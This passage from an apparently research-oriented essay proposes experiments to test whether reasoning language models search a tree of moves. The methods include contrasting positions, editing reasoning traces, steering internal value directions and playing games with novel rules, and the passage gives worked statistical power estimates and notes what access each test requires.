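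At smaller budgets, one long attempt also beat repeated ones. On the five Erdős problems, one long attempt with h1 reached a success rate of 82.5% for $138, including the cost of failures, while three separate attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. Like a search, a long attempt can build on its own failures, which independent samples can't do. With larger budgets, however, repeated attempts reached higher success rates, perhaps because a fresh start lets the model leave an unpromising approach.

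The text also has limits as a memory. When h1 summarized the work every ten turns, Gemini 3 Flash solved 72 of the 100 Putnam problems. With up to 200 turns between summaries, it solved only 60, although it could reread much more of its own work. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved fewer FATE-X problems with less frequent summaries, dropping from 65 at ten turns to 52 at 200. A search program keeps every node intact however large its tree grows, but a model that keeps its search in the text seems to do better when most of that text is regularly replaced by a summary.

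## Experiments that would confirm or refute the hypothesis

To test whether a reasoning model searches a tree, researchers can change one part of the supposed search, such as the outcome of a single line of play, and check whether the model's choice changes as it would in a tree search. This is a better test than looking at scores alone, which can't show whether the model is searching a tree.

### Why good moves are not enough

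A search program and a policy both take a position as input and output a probability for each move. If training has copied the program's probabilities into the policy exactly, the two will play alike in every position, and no number of recorded moves will distinguish them.

One way to distinguish search from recall of stored results is to change the rules after training, so that the stored results become wrong. Suppose the players in the coin game may now take one, three or four coins, and six coins remain. A player who still leaves a multiple of three takes three, and the opponent takes the other three and wins. A player who searches takes four, leaving two. The opponent can take only one of them, so the first player takes the last coin and wins.

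Researchers can also keep the position fixed and change an intermediate result, such as the model's conclusion about a later position, either in the text or in the activations. If the first move changes to match, the model must have been using that conclusion. A policy that goes straight from the position to the move has no such conclusion to change, because it never works out what happens two moves later.

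### What each view predicts

Two of the five marks are simple to check. To show alternatives, a trace must contain at least two moves from the same position. To test for a return to an earlier node, researchers can stop a model playing the 24 game just after it writes "back to the original numbers" and ask it to list the numbers it can now use. A model that has returned will list all four, while one that has not may include a result from the abandoned branch.

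The other three marks are harder to test, and the three views make different predictions about them:

| Experiment | Mark | Written search | Internal search | Policy with no tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions where the myopic and full-tree choices differ | Deeper values decide | Full-tree choice, with the decisive reply in the trace | Full-tree choice, even if the trace omits that reply | Myopic choice, unless training has absorbed the right one |
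| Changing the outcome of one deep branch in the text | Deeper values decide | First move changes as backup predicts | Little change, because the network evaluates the branch itself | No change, or one that follows the tone of the text |
| Lowering an internal value signal for one branch | Evaluation | Switch to another branch, after a worse written verdict | Switch to another branch, with or without a verdict | More doubt in general, but no switch |
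| Games with unfamiliar rules | Predicting consequences | Good play with a trace, poor play without one | Good play even without a trace | Habits from similar games, even where they lose |

A model might look a step or two ahead in its activations and write down the rest of the search. In most rows, its results would fall between those predicted for written search and for internal search, so each experiment should measure the size of an effect as well as whether it exists.

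### Positions where the two choices differ

The game should be small enough for a program to compute the outcome of every line of play. Researchers pick positions in which move A looks better after one step but move B is better once the opponent has replied. They also need a value estimate that describes the model's own preferences, and they should fit it on separate games so that it isn't tuned to the test positions.

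The model plays each position once, and the researchers keep the turns on which its trace includes the two moves and the reply that decides between them. They should also report the discarded turns. Chen and colleagues left out turns on which the chosen move was missing from the extracted tree, which makes sense when comparing rules for using a tree. But if a model often plays moves it never wrote about, that is evidence against written search.

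In the worked example from four-in-a-row, a full-tree player picks B with a probability of 0.62 and a myopic player with a probability of 0.45. If the model is in fact a full-tree player, each position provides on average

0.62 × ln(0.62 / 0.45) + 0.38 × ln(0.38 / 0.55) ≈ 0.058 nats

of evidence. (Evidence of *n* nats multiplies the odds by eⁿ.) Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the test therefore needs about 3.0 / 0.058, or 51 positions. With 50 positions, the possible results include these:

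| Times the model picks B | Odds |
|---|---|
| 31 | 18 to 1 for the full tree |
| 28 | 2.3 to 1 for the full tree |
| 25 | 3.4 to 1 for the myopic rule |
| 22 | 27 to 1 for the myopic rule |

A difference of three choices out of 50 separates strong evidence from almost none. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 51 positions only on average, so in a test of 50, a true full-tree player would fall short slightly more often than not. About 140 positions would give it a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1.

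A model that only partly uses deeper values is harder to detect. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would pick B about 54% of the time, and telling it apart from a myopic player would take about 200 positions on average. Using positions where the full-tree and myopic rules make more different predictions would help much more than adding positions. If the full-tree rule gave B a probability of 80% and the myopic rule 20%, four positions would be enough on average.

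The calculation also assumes that the positions are independent and the probabilities are known. If researchers gave the model the same position 50 times, one odd feature of the board could sway every answer. They also need more data when they have to estimate the value function from that same data. When Chen and colleagues tested their method on artificial moves, it failed to recognize the myopic player in one case, Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the fewest usable turns (211). Those turns all came from ordinary games, where many positions probably do little to distinguish between the rules.

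Even if the full-tree rule clearly did best, that would not show that the model had searched, because a policy that had learned the right choices would produce the same result.

### Changing the outcome of one branch

The same example gives exact predictions for an edit to the trace. The replies to A lead to values of 0.5 and −0.3, and the replies to B lead to values of 0.4 and 0.2. The table shows how often each kind of player should choose A after a change to one reply.

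| Change to the trace | Value of A | Value of B | Full-tree player picks A | Myopic player picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 0.2 | 38% | 55% |
| The dangerous reply to A is harmless (−0.3 becomes 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 57% | 55% |
| The other reply to A is worse than it seemed (0.5 becomes 0) | −0.3 | 0.2 | 38% | 55% |
| The stronger reply to B is much worse for the player (0.2 becomes −0.8) | −0.3 | −0.8 | 62% | 55% |

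The third row is the most useful control. It adds bad news about A, but the opponent already had a better reply, so backup leaves A's value unchanged. A model that just responds to how gloomy the text about A sounds would move away from A here, whereas a minimax player wouldn't. (A player that averages over replies, as MuZero does, would move slightly.)

How researchers make the edit matters, because models tend to ignore text that they wouldn't have written themselves. When Macar and colleagues inserted hand-written sentences into traces about blackmail, 24.5% had no visible effect on the text just after them. For sentences that they had sampled from the model, the figure was 11.4%. The branch experiment could use the same method:

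1. Find positions where the model is unsure about a reply, so that it sometimes judges it harmless and sometimes dangerous.
2. Cut the trace just before the paragraph about that reply, and sample the paragraph until there are enough examples of both judgments.
3. Discard any paragraph that also gives a verdict on the first move. Otherwise, the test would show only that the model follows a verdict it has just read.
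4. Let the model write the rest of the trace freely, including its comparison of the first moves, and record its choice.

This experiment differs from Chen and colleagues' deletion experiment mainly in its last step, since their model had to answer immediately. If the true probabilities are 38% and 57%, about 100 continuations for each judgment would detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. The continuations should come from many positions.

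A model that noticed the edit might behave differently, but this seems to be a minor problem. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on traces, half of which had been altered. Even when the models were warned that a trace might have been altered, their judgments were usually only modestly better than chance. On two of the three question sets, most results were not significantly better than chance even when the second half of the trace was missing. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. They could often identify a single inserted step if it was irrelevant to the problem, but not if it was on topic.

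The model is more likely to recalculate the line and restore its original judgment without mentioning the edit. The researchers should therefore record whether it examines the reply again. If the model leaves the edited judgment in place and its choice still doesn't change, that counts against written search. If it reverses the edited judgment before choosing, the trial doesn't test backup.

### Changing a value inside the network

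If editing a model's text doesn't change its output, the model may be evaluating the branch in its activations. To test this, researchers would have to find a value signal specific to a particular branch rather than to the whole problem.

Researchers could begin with many traces in which the model discusses both A and B from the same position. For each branch, they would measure how often the model succeeds after choosing it, then subtract the average for that position to remove the effect of difficulty. The difference between the average activations for good and bad branches gives a direction. In a new trace, they would shift the activations along this direction only at the tokens about A, then let the model choose a branch. The change would reach later tokens through attention.

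If the direction carries a value that the model uses, lowering that value for either A or B alone should move the choice to the other. Lowering it for both by the same amount should leave the preference roughly unchanged. If the direction instead carries a general signal of doubt, the model should recheck its work in every case.

Researchers can already make a model more likely to express doubt at a chosen point in a trace. In *VERS* (2026), one system describes a model's activations in words, the researchers edit the description, and another system converts the edit into a vector to add to the activations. When they added doubt once, just before an ordinary paragraph, the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt in 35.1% of continuations, compared with 8.8% without the edit and 6.5% with a random vector of the same length. They kept the edit small because, at larger strengths, even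 the control edits suppressed doubt.

Random changes may be too weak a control. When Xu and colleagues zeroed their value neurons, they also tried zeroing neurons selected with Wanda, a general method for ranking parts of a network by importance. In one layer, zeroing the Wanda neurons lowered accuracy by 27 points, although the method has nothing to do with reward. Zeroing random neurons in that layer lowered it by only 1.8 points, and zeroing value neurons lowered it by 61.6. A branch experiment should likewise test directions that affect the network's performance but don't predict which branch is better.

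A successful intervention also doesn't show that the model normally relies on the signal, as Cheng and colleagues point out about their own confidence direction. In their study, two nearly perpendicular directions (average cosine similarity of 0.028) changed backtracking about equally, so more than one direction can produce the effect. Without steering, a stronger confidence signal went with a higher chance of stopping in two of their three models (rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64), but there was no correlation in the third. The equivalent check for branches is whether the model usually follows the branch with the higher reading in unaltered traces.

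If the model doesn't switch, the researchers may have found the wrong direction. A negative result would be stronger evidence if the same method had worked on a network known to compare plans, such as the Sokoban agents.

### Games with unfamiliar rules

A model cannot have memorized a strategy for a new game, and several tools now make such games easy to produce. *Ludax* (2025) introduces a language for describing board games so that a computer can simulate them quickly. A general language model wrote new games in it without special training. In *AI GameStore* (2026), two people played 30 existing games and proposed a new variant of each for a language model to program.

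A third source, *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), uses 121 two-player grid games, most of which nobody had publicly proposed before. It already includes artificial players suitable for comparison, among them one that approximates a human novice and one that approximates a search to a depth of five. In the study, language models judged how fair and enjoyable the games were, but the same games could also test how models play.

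A model could play even a new game well by relying on general habits, such as taking the center or blocking a threat. To test for this, researchers should use pairs of games that differ in one rule, and positions in which that rule reverses the best move. For example, three in a row might win in one version and lose in the other. They should also sort the positions by how many steps ahead a player must look to find the right move. A model that relies on habit would do badly wherever habit favors the wrong move, even if looking two steps ahead were enough to find the right one. A model that searches would handle the rule change but get worse as the required depth increased.

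Each model should play both with a full trace and with an instruction to answer immediately. If it handles reversed positions only with the trace, it needs the text for its calculations. If it also handles them without writing, it probably works out some consequences in its activations. The model should get no feedback between positions, because it could learn the new game from its results. Researchers should also keep the games private until the test is over.

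A model that searches might still fail because it can't apply the new rule. To check for this, researchers can give the model a position and a few moves, ask it for the resulting position, and use only the games in which it reliably answers correctly.

Chen and colleagues cite research showing that people also use quick, flat simulations when they first meet a game, so shallow play in a new game wouldn't distinguish models from people either. A better test is whether the model's moves are predicted best by the novice artificial player or by the one that searches five steps ahead.

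### Results that would not settle the matter

Counting words such as "wait" measures a style of writing more than a search. Cheng and colleagues found that the word often introduces only another check of the same answer. The style can also depend on the opening word. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that starting a trace with "Okay" pushed models towards backtracking, while "To" pushed them towards a straight line of reasoning. Encouraging backtracking raised performance by up to 60% on arithmetic with altered rules, but the straight style did better on other problems. Backtracking can therefore greatly affect the result, but this doesn't show that the model compares branches.

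A stricter definition of a reversal doesn't solve the problem by itself. For the model that reasons without writing, Cui and Ye count a reversal only if one answer leads for at least three steps and a different answer later leads for at least three and becomes the final answer. This excludes brief fluctuations, but a process that slowly gathers evidence about four fixed options would still meet the definition.

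Higher scores for longer traces are ambiguous evidence of tree search, since a longer trace may instead contain more independent guesses or more checks of a single answer. Researchers would have to compare traces of equal length, some with branches that build on each other and some with separate attempts.

Probes can also seem to find a plan when the task needs none. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where a probe could predict many of the future tokens. Like Nainani and colleagues, they call it planning only if a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

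In the main example, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, features for "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a", and removing them made "an" less likely. By contrast, a model that represents "Austin" while reading "the capital of Texas" isn't planning when it writes "is", because it would write "is" anyway.

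In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that a probe and a causal test can give very different results. They had models from three families complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In the other models, almost none did, because those models were still taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

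Causal tests are also harder to do, which may be one reason there are fewer of them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the research question from the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, along with a trained network, but withheld the findings. The agents recovered 8.3 of the 11 findings on average. They usually found similar concepts with probes but had trouble using them to change the network's behavior.

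### Who can run the tests

The four experiments need different kinds of access:

| Experiment | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Positions where the choices differ | The full trace |
| Changing one branch | The full trace, and a way to have the model continue from an edited one |
| Changing an internal value | The weights |
| Unfamiliar rules | Only the moves, though the trace helps to interpret them |

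For most proprietary models, outsiders can properly run only the last of these. In the tournament by Chen and colleagues, the models with only summaries included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, and a branch missing from a summary may still have been in the full trace. Napa and colleagues had to exclude proprietary frontier models because the models' interfaces don't let users supply the beginning of a chain of thought.

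Researchers can do some of these tests without a model's weights. Qwen3-Max's weights weren't public, but its full traces were, so researchers could test how its choices relate to its written tree. They couldn't look for a value signal inside the model. Developers could run all four experiments on their own models and publish the results without releasing weights or raw traces. Until they do, a negative result from open models won't rule out tree search in proprietary ones. A positive result would at least show that a language model can learn to search a tree.
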